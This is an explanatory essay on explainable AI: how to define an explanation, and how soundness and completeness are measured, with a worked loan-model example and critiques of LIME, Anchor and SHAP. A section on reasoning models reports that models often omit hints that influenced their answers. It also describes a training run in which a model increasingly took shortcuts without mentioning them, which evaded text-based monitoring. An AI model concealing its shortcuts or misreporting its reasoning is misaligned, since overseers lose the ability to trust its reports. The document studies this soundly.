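# Criteria for a good explanation of a machine-learning model, and whether explanation can be defined

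## The four criteria and the question of definition

An explanation of a machine-learning model is information offered to someone to show why the model gave an output or how it works. Banks, insurers and hospitals use models whose inner workings nobody can read as a list of reasons, and the research field that tries to supply those reasons is called explainable AI, or XAI. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) concluded that the field had no agreement on what an explanation is, and they named four properties that a general account should ensure: soundness, completeness, compactness and comprehensibility. The philosopher Andrés Páez quotes that conclusion in *Axe the X in XAI* (2026) and doubts that anyone can define explanation by necessary and sufficient conditions.

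Guidotti and colleagues complained in their survey that the field was disordered. Some researchers produced a set of rules, others a decision tree, others a typical example, and all of them called the result an explanation. In the preprint, Guidotti and colleagues wrote that the field had "completely ignored" the need for a common formalism; the published wording, which Páez quotes, is milder. They introduced the four properties with "e.g.", so the list is not closed, and they did not define the properties together. They singled out comprehensibility as the one nobody had seriously tried to measure, and expected it to be hard to measure because a measure must account for the reader's expertise and available time.

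Eight years later, in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) still find no consensus on what constitutes an explanation. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanations were supposed to achieve. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

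### Models and what people call explanations of them

A trained model is a function that takes a description of a case, broken up into features such as a person's income or the brightness of a pixel, and returns an output such as a class, a score or a decision. A learning algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, write the output as Model(*X*; θ(*X*ᵗʳ)), where *X* is the input, θ the parameters and *X*ᵗʳ the training data. One can therefore look for the reason for an output in the features of the input, the parameters or the training examples. Access to all of a neural network's parameters is not enough, because, as Páez points out, it is unclear how to interpret them in terms of the original features.

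Take a very small model for deciding on loans, the loan model. It has four yes/no features: steady income (*I*), low debt (*D*), a guarantor (*G*) and home ownership (*H*). It approves an application if income is steady and debt is low, or if there is a guarantor:

approve = (*I* and *D*) or *G*

Four yes/no features allow 16 inputs. Eight of them include a guarantor, and the model approves all eight. Of the eight without one, it approves the two that combine steady income with low debt, one for a homeowner and one for a tenant. That makes 10 approvals out of 16, and home ownership never affects the result. Applicant A has all four features, and the model approves A's loan. This one-line model is simple enough to understand without an explanation, but it is a useful example because anyone can check a claim about it against every possible input, which can't be done for a large neural network.

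The products that researchers call explanations differ a good deal in kind:

- A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the original and takes its place as an explanation. For a model *f*, the aim is a readable model *M* such that *M*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*).
- A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain output, for instance "if there is a guarantor, approve".
- A feature attribution gives each feature of an input a score for its part in the output.
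- A counterfactual describes a minimal change to the input that would alter the output. A refused applicant might learn that a guarantor would have secured the loan.
- A prototype is an example, either from the data or made up, that represents a group of similar cases.
- A circuit is a part of a neural network, some of its units and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests such claims by holding everything outside the circuit at its average activity and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

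A surrogate is itself a model, and one can run it on new cases. A prototype may be just a single record from a database, and a feature attribution is a list of numbers. Any definition that covers all six has to be based on something that a function, a record and a list of numbers have in common.

Explanations also differ in what they explain. Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable if a person can follow the reasoning that leads to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable if a person can understand only the reasons for a single decision. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of someone who asks why a bank rejected their loan, where a good answer need not explain the whole system. In the loan model, "A has a guarantor" concerns one approval, while the formula covers all sixteen inputs. The same statement can therefore be a good explanation of one output and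 a bad explanation of the model. For large models, global explanations usually cover less than the word "global" suggests. Christoph Molnar's chapter *Methods Overview* describes global methods as ones that focus on datasets, and a dataset holds only some of the inputs a model could receive.

### First definitions of the criteria

Two of the four names, soundness and completeness, come from formal logic. A set of rules for deriving statements is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed the terms by analogy to describe explanations. They defined soundness as the extent to which each component of an explanation truthfully describes the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness as the extent to which the explanation describes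 all of that system ("the whole truth").

They needed the distinction for an experiment with a music recommender, in which they wanted to vary the two separately. The recommender picked artists by finding the 15 listeners most similar to the user, and then picked songs with the combined predictions of 100 decision trees. To lower soundness, the researchers explained the choice of songs with a single tree that imitated the hundred, or with a tree that asked about only one feature. To lower completeness, they left things out: some participants saw five of the similar listeners instead of fifteen, and no overview of how the parts worked together. An explanation can therefore be true in every part and leave out most of the system, or touch on every part and misdescribe some of them. (With 17 participants, the researchers judged completeness the more important of the two for users' understanding.)

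The analogy with logic is loose. Kulesza and colleagues treat soundness as a matter of degree, whereas a deductive system is either sound or not. Completeness differs more. In logic there is a fixed class of truths for the system to derive, but "all of the underlying system" has no such boundary. It might include the recommender's program code, or the listening habits of the 200,000 people whose data went into it. Measuring how complete an explanation is therefore requires first deciding what there is to explain.

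Compactness is the size of an explanation, measured in features, rules, tree nodes or bits. Mucsányi and colleagues describe it as citing fewer causes. Comprehensibility is how well a given person can understand and use the explanation. The early literature conflated the two. Guidotti and colleagues found that some works approximated the complexity of an explanation by the depth of a tree or the number of rules. Counting rules requires only the explanation, while comprehensibility also depends on the reader. Assessing soundness requires comparing the explanation with the model, and assessing completeness requires comparing it with whatever there was to explain. The criteria therefore require different kinds of evidence, and measuring one successfully does not guarantee that another can be measured.

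Mucsányi and colleagues give a different list of criteria. It includes soundness, simplicity and human comprehensibility, and adds generality, relevance to the user's goal, interactivity and a clear contrast with an alternative outcome, but it has no criterion called completeness. Moshkovitz and colleagues do include completeness, but they consider an explanation complete if it covers enough for its intended use, which is a much weaker requirement than covering everything.

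### What a definition would have to do

The kind of definition Páez doubts is the classical kind in philosophy, which lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A necessary condition for being a square is one that every square meets, such as having four sides. A sufficient condition is one that only squares meet. A classical definition of a square is a closed plane figure with four sides of equal length whose neighbouring sides meet at right angles.

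Such a definition can be too wide, including things that don't belong, or too narrow, excluding things that do. "A four-sided, closed plane figure" is too wide for a square because it includes every rectangle, and "a red four-sided regular figure" is too narrow because a square might be blue. Both examples come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, which holds that a correct definition has no *possible* counterexample, so a blue square would count against the second definition even if none had ever existed. A definition can also be too wide and too narrow at once. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Evaluating definitions* gives the example of defining a chair as a piece of furniture for sitting which has four legs, which includes some benches and excludes a chair on a single pedestal. Only a stipulative definition, which introduces a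 new meaning for a word, is exempt from this test, because it doesn't claim to capture what people already meant.

A definition of explanation can easily be too wide or too narrow. "Any true statement about the model" is too wide because it admits a remark about the size of the model's file. "A set of if-then rules that reproduces the model's outputs" is too narrow because it excludes prototypes and counterfactuals. Early in their survey, Guidotti and colleagues offer a working definition of an explanation as an interface between humans and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. Read strictly, this definition excludes lists of feature importance, which they count as a kind of explanation. A list of scores for one applicant cannot serve as a proxy for the model because it doesn't indicate what the model would decide about the next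 applicant. McDonnell (2023) reports in *The Philosophy of X in XAI* that philosophy has no consensus yet either on the necessary and sufficient conditions for counting as an explanation.

The survey's call for a common formalism runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether a criterion has an exact definition has to be settled separately for each of the four. Size looks easy to define and comprehensibility looks hard, for the reasons that Guidotti and colleagues gave. Exact definitions of all four would still leave open what an explanation is.

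The four criteria together could define an explanation, or only a good one. The survey says that an explanation "should guarantee" these properties, which fits either reading. McDonnell gives a case that shows the difference. A lender's system rejects an applicant, and the explanation is that the applicant's employment contract is too short. That is true, but because of biased training data the system would have rejected the applicant for their ethnicity in any case. McDonnell holds that the statement still seems to qualify as an explanation, though an incomplete or misleading one. If that is right, an explanation doesn't have to be highly complete, but a good one does. Anyone who builds the criteria into the definition must also say how much of each is enough, because all four come in degrees. Moshkovitz and colleagues take a middle position on faithfulness, their word for consistency with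 the model's behaviour. They hold that an explanation that claims to reflect a model typically needs faithfulness, but that faithfulness is rarely sufficient on its own.

Recent proposals for defining explanation in other terms refer to the person who receives it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative of some target group understand a given matter, in a given context and with a given goal. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines it as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. These definitions lead to different conclusions when a bank sends an applicant an accurate account of its model that the applicant cannot follow at all. The applicant has received an explanation by the 2025 definition, but not by the 2026 definition, because the account contributed nothing to understanding.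 *Explanation Beyond Intuition* introduces accuracy and intelligibility only at the next step, as part of what makes a model explainable, so it in effect treats soundness and comprehensibility as marks of a successful explanation, not as parts of the definition.

Researchers also use "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe the features that an explanation mentions, which is separate from defining explanation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), for example, describes one method as producing if-then rules that are "sufficient conditions for a prediction". The method looks for a rule such that at least a set share of the inputs it applies to, say 95%, receive the same output as the case in question, so a "sufficient" rule can have exceptions. In the loan model, a guarantor is sufficient for approval without exception, but it is not necessary, because steady income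 and low debt also lead to approval. These facts describe which inputs lead to which outputs. Someone could know all sixteen of the model's outputs and still not know whether the sentence "the model approved A because A has a guarantor" counts as an explanation.

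## Soundness: whether the explanation is true of the model

To measure soundness, we need to know what the explanation implies about the model, which depends on the explanation's form. A surrogate implies an output for every input, while a rule covers only the inputs that meet its conditions. We can check the scores in a feature attribution only once we know what they measure. Singh and Cyras (2025), in *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, call explaining sound "if the model behaves the way the explanations say". They then formulate soundness separately for feature importance, counterfactuals and rules, with at least one metric specific to each.

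Their definition concerns the model's input/output behaviour, so an explanation can satisfy it and still be wrong about the process inside the model.

### Surrogates, rules and counterfactuals

The usual measure for a surrogate *M* of a model *f* is fidelity, the share of inputs in some set *X* on which the two agree:

fidelity(*M*, *f*) = (number of *x* in *X* with *M*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / (number of *x* in *X*)

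The surrogate "approve only with a guarantor" refuses all eight applicants without a guarantor, but the loan model approves the two of them with steady income and low debt. The surrogate therefore matches the loan model on 14 of the 16 inputs, a fidelity of 87.5%.

Both errors are about applicants the loan model approves without a guarantor. The surrogate is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else. Fidelity also depends on which applicants are in *X*. If 30% of a bank's real applicants have steady income and low debt but no guarantor, the same surrogate has a fidelity of 70%. A surrogate that approves everybody explains nothing but still agrees with the loan model on 10 of the 16 inputs, so a fidelity score means little unless it is compared with the score of such a trivial surrogate.

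For a rule, the corresponding measure is precision, the share of inputs meeting the rule's conditions for which the model gives the output that the rule predicts. The loan model approves six of the eight inputs with steady income, so the rule "steady income, so approve" has a precision of 75%. The two exceptions have high debt and no guarantor.

A rule with exceptions can apply equally to people who received opposite decisions. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) gives an invented example in which a bank's system approves Bessie's loan, declines Clive's, and gives both the same explanation, that they are aged 30 to 45 and earn 50,000 to 70,000. In the loan model, the two exceptions have steady income, as do the six applicants whose approval steady income is supposed to explain.

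A counterfactual makes a narrower claim, that one particular change would alter the output. The requirement that this claim be true is usually called *validity*, and it also appears in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). Checking it takes one run of the model on the changed input, and an explainer's score is the share of its counterfactuals that pass. Suppose the loan model refuses an applicant who has steady income, high debt, no guarantor and no home. An explainer that offered "with a guarantor you would have been approved" and "with a home you would have been approved" would score 50%, because only the first is valid.

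### Sufficient reasons

Some explainers aim for rules without any exceptions. Let *v* be the input to explain and *S* a set of its features. The values of those features are a sufficient reason for the output if the following condition holds:

for every input *x*: if *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for every *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*)

A set of feature values is a sufficient reason for an output if every input that shares those values gets that output. Applicant A has all four features. Steady income and low debt together are a sufficient reason for A's approval, because the model approves all four inputs that share those two values. A guarantor alone is also sufficient. Steady income alone is not, because of the two exceptions above. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call a sufficient reason an *abductive explanation* only if dropping any feature would make it insufficient, and both of A's qualify.

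They also give a condition for contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why not something else?". A set of features *Y* meets this condition if at least one input differs from *v* only in features in *Y* and gets a different output. No single change can get A refused, but losing the guarantor and either steady income or low debt can. A's approval therefore has two minimal contrastive explanations, {*G*, *I*} and {*G*, *D*}.

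A sufficient reason is thus a rule with 100% precision over the whole input space. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) also uses a weaker version for models too complex to analyse, in which *x* ranges only over a sample, such as the training data. That version is quick to check, but if the sample contains no refused applicant with steady income, steady income passes as a sufficient reason for approval.

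### How often popular explainers fail the exact condition

LIME and Anchor, two widely used explainers, test the model on inputs similar to the one they explain rather than on the whole input space. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs on those inputs and reports the features with the largest weights. Anchor searches for a rule whose precision, estimated from samples, exceeds a chosen threshold.

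In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested whether explanations from LIME and Anchor were true of the model. They trained boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, on five datasets, and had LIME or Anchor explain the output for every distinct record. They treated each explanation as a set of feature values that should guarantee the output. An explanation failed if a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, found any possible input with the same values and a different output.

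| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | LIME explanations refuted | Anchor explanations refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | income above $50,000 | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| lending | whether a loan turns out bad | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| recidivism | reoffending after release from prison | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| compas | a defendant's risk of reoffending | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| german | good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% |

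The spread depends partly on how many features it takes to determine an output. On the lending data, a correct explanation needed 1.4 features on average, and Anchor gave 1.3. On the german data, the corrected explanations had 9.0 features on average, and Anchor gave 2.2.

These rates overstate the chance that an explanation will mislead a real person, because one counterexample is enough to refute an explanation, even if it is a combination of features that nobody has. Anchor's rules are also meant only to have high precision, so a rule that holds for 96% of similar inputs can meet that standard and still count as refuted in the table. The experiment does show that these explanations are not guarantees. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) reports a similar result for Anchor and a second rule-finding method, whose rules often failed when the researchers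 required them to be consistent with the model on all possible inputs.

Some counterexamples are ordinary, though. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a small model to sort animals into seven classes, and it classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor's explanation was that the animal has no hair, gives no milk, has no teeth and has no fins. The same is true of the toad in the dataset, which the model classified as an amphibian.

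### Proving a sufficient reason

With 16 inputs, a researcher can check a sufficient reason by listing them all. With 40 yes/no features there are about a trillion inputs, so listing them is impractical and the researcher can use a solver instead. The researcher writes the model as a set of formulas, fixes the features in *S* at their values, and adds the requirement that the output be different. The solver then searches for an input that meets all these conditions, which would be a counterexample. If it proves that the conditions contradict each other, no counterexample exists and *S* is a sufficient reason.

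In the loan model, the formulas for {*I*, *D*} require steady income, low debt and a refusal. The model refuses only when "*I* and *D*" is false, which contradicts the first two requirements, so no input satisfies all three.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev go through the procedure for a very small neural network with two yes/no inputs. The network adds the inputs, subtracts 0.5, replaces a negative result with zero, and outputs 1 if anything is left. For the input (1, 0) it outputs 1. The algorithm begins with both features fixed and tries to release them one at a time:

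1. It releases the first feature. If that feature becomes 0, the sum is −0.5 and the output changes to 0, so the feature has to stay in the explanation.
2. It releases the second feature. If that feature becomes 1, the sum is 1.5 and the output remains 1, so the feature can go.

What remains is the first feature alone. For a model with more features, the same loop needs one call to the solver per feature.

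The animal model is small enough for a reader to follow the proof by hand. It has one tiny tree for each of its seven classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Ignatiev and colleagues' method replaced Anchor's explanation of the pit viper with six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Those six values fix the scores of the six other classes, which lie between −0.0552 and −0.0537. The score for "reptile" then depends only on whether the animal is venomous. It is 0.0290 if the animal is venomous and −0.0445 if not, both higher than any other class's score. The model therefore classifies every possible animal with those six values as a reptile. The toad doesn't meet the conditions because it has no tail, which raises its score for "amphibian" to 0.0079.

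Exact solvers soon become too slow for realistic neural networks, so *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier that computes bounds instead. For each rival class, the verifier calculates an upper limit on how far the rival's score could rise above the predicted class's score. If all these limits are below zero, the output can't change. This proof is sound, but the limits may be higher than necessary, so the verifier can fail to recognise that an output can't change. An explanation can therefore keep pixels that it does not need.

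The method gains speed by releasing many pixels at once, but it must check their combined effect, because two features can each be unnecessary alone and still matter together. The model still approves applicant A if either the guarantor or the steady income is removed, but not if both are. FAME therefore adds up the worst-case contributions of all the pixels it would release and checks that the total cannot change the output.

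In this way Boumazouza and colleagues produced explanations with guarantees for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Exact methods cannot do this. The guarantee is narrower than the condition for the loan model because it covers only images in which the released pixels stay within a set distance of their original values. It does not cover an image with a completely different background.

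An explainer can also lose its theoretical guarantees in implementation, as Sokol and Flach (2020) warned in *Explainability Fact Sheets*. This has happened to PyXAI, a formal explainer that computes abductive and contrastive explanations for tree-based models. Responding to reported errors in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, its developers confirm one bug, which mishandled tied votes between trees and in some cases produced incorrect explanations. They have since fixed it.

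PyXAI's developers attribute many of the other reported errors to a difference in definitions. Their example is a model that outputs yes for anyone aged over 5 and up to 30, and for anyone over 5 who has not had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated person of 25, "aged 25" is a sufficient reason, so their critics count "over 5 and unvaccinated" as wrong because it includes a feature that isn't needed. PyXAI's developers look for the most general conditions instead of the person's exact values, and by that standard the longer explanation is correct. Both explanations are sufficient reasons, and the two groups disagree about which sufficient reasons count as minimal, so this part of the dispute does not bear on soundness.

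### What a feature's score says

Feature attributions are harder to judge than sufficient reasons, which either hold or fail. A score of 0.2 for "guarantor" is neither true nor false until we know what it measures. Different explainers can even give opposite directions for a feature's effect. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows a neural network's prediction that one patient has diabetes. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, gives the patient's body mass index a negative score, while another method, integrated gradients, gives it a positive one.

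SHAP at least has an exact definition. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players. The players here are the features, and the payoff *w*(*S*) of a set of features is the model's average output when those features keep their values and all the others vary. A feature's score is the average change in *w* when one fixes that feature, taken over every order in which one could fix all the features:

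*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *w*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *w*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain feature *i*.

If approval by the loan model counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and all 16 inputs are equally likely, the average output is 10/16, or 0.625. For applicant A, the guarantor scores 5/24, steady income and low debt score 2/24 each, and home ownership scores 0. These scores add up to 0.375, the difference between A's output of 1 and the average. They seem reasonable.

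Applicant B has low debt and a guarantor but no steady income. The only abductive explanation of B's approval is the guarantor. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature irrelevant to an output if it appears in no abductive explanation of that output, so B's income and debt are both irrelevant. As long as B has the guarantor, no change to either can affect the decision. SHAP nevertheless gives low debt a score of +1/24 and the lack of steady income a score of −2/24. Both scores are correct as statements about averages. Fixing debt at low across all sixteen inputs, for instance, raises the approval rate from 10/16 to 12/16. But a reader would be mistaken to take +1/24 to mean that low debt helped B get the loan.

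Létoffé and colleagues give an example in which SHAP gives an irrelevant feature a higher score than the feature that determines the output. A model has two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature completely determines the output of 1, but its SHAP score is 0. The average output over all inputs is 3/4, so fixing the first feature before the second raises the average by 1/4. Fixing it after the second lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, so the two effects cancel. The second feature, which is irrelevant for this input, scores 1/4.

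*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every number of features from four upwards, there is a yes/no function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. The theorem doesn't establish how common these functions are among models people train in practice.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's ranking of the most important features with a ranking based on sufficient reasons, using models trained on 11 datasets and a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two, but the results in their table are more mixed. The rankings often agree on simple problems, with an average overlap of 0.84 on the small iris dataset and about 0.7 on another small one. The average is around 0.2 or lower on several larger datasets and 0 on images of handwritten digits.

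One defense of SHAP is that attribution and relevance are different measures, so a mismatch between them is not a fault in either. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and gives two answers. First, a score of 0 for a feature that decides the output will mislead people, whatever technical meaning the score is given. Second, earlier advocates gave the scores an everyday meaning, for example that two feature values with the same influence on the prediction receive equal contributions, and the counterexamples contradict that meaning.

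The defence works if the reader takes the scores strictly as averages over hypothetical inputs. Few readers of a bank's letter will do that, and the usual label, "feature importance", encourages the other reading. Whether an attribution is sound therefore depends on what its provider means by the scores, and a provider who doesn't say has made no claim that could be sound.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, trace the problem to the payoff function, not to Shapley's way of dividing the payoff. In their 2026 paper, they favour a corrected version in which a set of features has a payoff of 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. With this payoff, B's guarantor scores 1 and everything else scores 0, while A's guarantor scores 2/3 and A's income and debt score 1/6 each. A feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

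*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) considers methods, such as SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and which treat features separately when the model does. It proves that if the class of possible models is rich enough, someone using these scores is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at two common tasks: finding a change that would lead to a better outcome, and detecting that a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

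### Deletion tests

Since scores are so hard to interpret, many researchers test them by experiment. If a feature is important, removing it should change the output. *CID* (2025) uses two common versions of this test, here for a set *S* of features that an explanation names as important, where *p* is the model's predicted probability:

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *S*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* with only *S*)

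A good explanation should have a high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency, since the output should drop when the important features go and hold up when only they remain. (This "sufficiency" is a measured difference for one altered input. It guarantees nothing about other inputs.)

The same explanation can score well on one version and badly on the other. Suppose someone explains A's approval by the guarantor, and "removing" a feature means switching it to no. Without the guarantor, the model still approves A because of the steady income and low debt, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible result here. With only the guarantor, the model also approves A, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible. The guarantor is a sufficient reason for approval, but the explanation scores badly on comprehensiveness because A's income and debt together are another.

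A more serious flaw is that a model has no "missing" setting for a feature, so the tester has to substitute another value. *CID* uses the feature's average over the dataset. If half of all applicants have a guarantor, the average is 0.5, a value no real applicant has. The altered input is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on it may reveal little about how the model treats real cases. A large drop could mean that the feature mattered or that the input had become nonsense.

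Rawal and colleagues add that these tests favour some explainers over others. LIME and SHAP also work by altering inputs artificially, so a test that does the same tends to score them higher because they share its assumptions. Their alternative, AXE, uses only records in the dataset and measures how well the top-ranked features alone predict the model's output. But if the homeowners in a dataset were exactly the people with guarantors, home ownership would predict the loan model's outputs as well as having a guarantor does. An explanation that named home ownership would then score as well as one that named the guarantor, even though the model doesn't use home ownership.

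Another reply is to test explainers on benchmarks with a known answer. Researchers take a model simple enough to read, work out the correct attribution, and see whether an explainer finds it. But it is hard to decide what counts as correct. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and Rawal and colleagues point out that benchmarks commonly use these weights as the correct answer for every input. Many scoring methods then compare only the order and signs of the features, so an explanation would get the same score whether the true weights were 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01, though in the second model one feature has nearly all the weight. An explainer that does well on a readable model may also fail on an unreadable one.

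Haufe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness* that the field has worked in the wrong order. Researchers should first define the problem an explanation should solve, then derive what a correct answer would be, and only then design methods. Their main evidence is that popular attribution methods assign importance to features that have no statistical connection with what the model predicts, and that popular faithfulness metrics reward this.

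For example, suppose one sensor records the temperature plus some electrical noise, and a second sensor records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so it relies heavily on the second sensor even though that sensor carries no information about the temperature. An attribution that gives the second sensor a large score is true of the model, but it is misleading for someone who wants to learn what goes along with high temperatures. Haufe and colleagues' finding therefore shows that people also use these attributions to answer questions about the world, where a different standard of correctness applies. It doesn't show that the attributions are unsound, meaning false about the model.

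### The same outputs from a different process

Fidelity, precision, sufficient reasons and deletion tests all rely on the model's outputs, and outputs do not determine how a model works. The loan model approves if

(*I* and *D*) or *G*

A second model might approve if

(*I* or *G*) and (*D* or *G*)

The two formulas agree on all 16 inputs. A third model could store the 16 answers in a table and look them up. The statement "the model combines income and debt first, and then considers the guarantor" is true of a program that follows the first formula step by step, and false of the other two. Each of the three is a surrogate for the others with 100% fidelity, so no experiment on their outputs could distinguish them.

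Faithfulness is soundness about the model's inner process. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that an explanation is trustworthy only if it reflects the processes on which the model's predictions rest. This is difficult to check because there is usually no ground truth, meaning no independently known correct explanation to compare with. Schuster and Boge accept agreement between several explainers as a good sign but not as proof, since all the methods may give the same wrong explanation. They therefore first require each method to give consistent explanations for closely related cases. Meeting this requirement doesn't show that a method is right, because it can be consistently wrong.

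Intervening inside the model gives more direct evidence. Circuit experiments, for example, hold everything outside a proposed circuit at its average activity. These tests can distinguish models that agree on every output. But holding the rest of the network at its average activity, like deletion, may put the network in a state it never enters by itself.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what someone wants to know. A refused applicant who wonders whether a guarantor would help needs only a fact about inputs and outputs. The loan model is so small that all sixteen of its outputs are already known, so knowing its process doesn't help anyone predict them. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of a large network's possible inputs, so a true account of its process is one of the few grounds for predicting its outputs on the rest.

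### What language models write about their own reasoning

Many large language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The same network generates both the reasoning and the answer, and training that rewards correct answers does not by itself make the reasoning an accurate description of the computation behind them. Its faithfulness to that computation therefore has to be measured, even though it reads like a report of how the model reached its answer.

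*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges a known influence on their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both now old models, mentioned it in 25% and 39% of such cases on average. The method supplies part of the missing ground truth, since the researchers know one thing that affected the answer.

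If an explanation omits a hint and presents a calculation as the basis for an answer that the model would not have given without that hint, the explanation is false about the process as well as incomplete.

Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the text might have concluded that the model had largely stopped cheating. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a penalty can teach a model to leave things out, which makes the text less useful as evidence of what the model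 is doing.

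## Completeness: how much the explanation covers

A model that follows a hint but leaves it out of its written reasoning has given an incomplete explanation. Researchers who try to measure completeness use the word for at least five quantities. It can mean how much of the system an explanation describes, how many inputs it applies to, whether every input gets an explanation, whether a set of scores adds up to the output, or whether a circuit contains every part of the network that matters. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that papers on explanation often use one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

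### The share of the system

Kulesza and colleagues used "completeness" to mean telling the whole truth about the system. In their experiment with the music recommender, they varied it by changing how many of four types of information an explanation contained: which song features the system can use, how it works overall, why it made a particular choice, and how certain it is. The most complete explanations contained all four, and the least complete contained two.

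Participants who received the most complete explanations made an average of 5.5 correct remarks about song features and 4.6 wrong ones, while the others made 4.3 correct and 6.3 wrong. But the types of information were not equally useful. Only two participants mentioned the recommender's certainty, and Kulesza and colleagues found no sign that this information improved anyone's understanding. Measuring completeness by counting types therefore treats a helpful addition the same as one that readers ignore.

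The later paper *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) repeats the definition and adds that a complete explanation does not omit *important* information about the model. Its example is an explanation that shows only the ten most informative of a model's 10,000 features for each prediction. This explanation covers 0.1% of the features, but it may omit very little important information if those ten nearly always determine the prediction.

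If a model is simple enough, an explanation can describe all of it, and nobody has to decide which parts are important. The same paper presents a program that sorts messages into folders by topic. The program uses only the number of messages in each folder and how often each word occurs there, and its explanations showed both.

Readers are poor judges of whether an explanation is complete. In the music experiment, every participant had a full list of the features the recommender could use, yet each at some point assumed it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. *How people detect incomplete explanations* examines why some causal explanations seem more complete than others, even though any of them could be elaborated further. In its two experiments, people rated a chain, in which A causes B and B causes C, as more complete than an explanation in which A and B each cause C.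 The loan model has the second structure, because approval can come either from income and debt or from a guarantor. People might therefore judge a full description of the model less complete than a chain that omits half of it.

### The share of inputs

Sokol and Flach define completeness as how well an explanation generalises beyond the case for which someone produced it. They have in mind a reader who learns why the model approved one applicant and applies the lesson to similar applicants. One of their measures is the share of inputs to which the explanation applies, usually called coverage:

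coverage = (number of inputs the explanation applies to) / (number of all inputs)

The rule "guarantor, so approve" applies to 8 of the loan model's 16 inputs, a coverage of 50%. It explains 8 of the 10 approvals, or 80%, and none of the six refusals. The first percentage is useful to a bank that wants to know how many of its decisions the rule explains, and the second to someone who wants to know why the model approves people.

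A second rule, "steady income and low debt, so approve", applies to four inputs. Two of them also have a guarantor, so the two rules together cover 10 inputs, which are all the approvals. Covering all 16 inputs also requires two rules for refusal: "no guarantor and no steady income, so refuse" and "no guarantor and high debt, so refuse".

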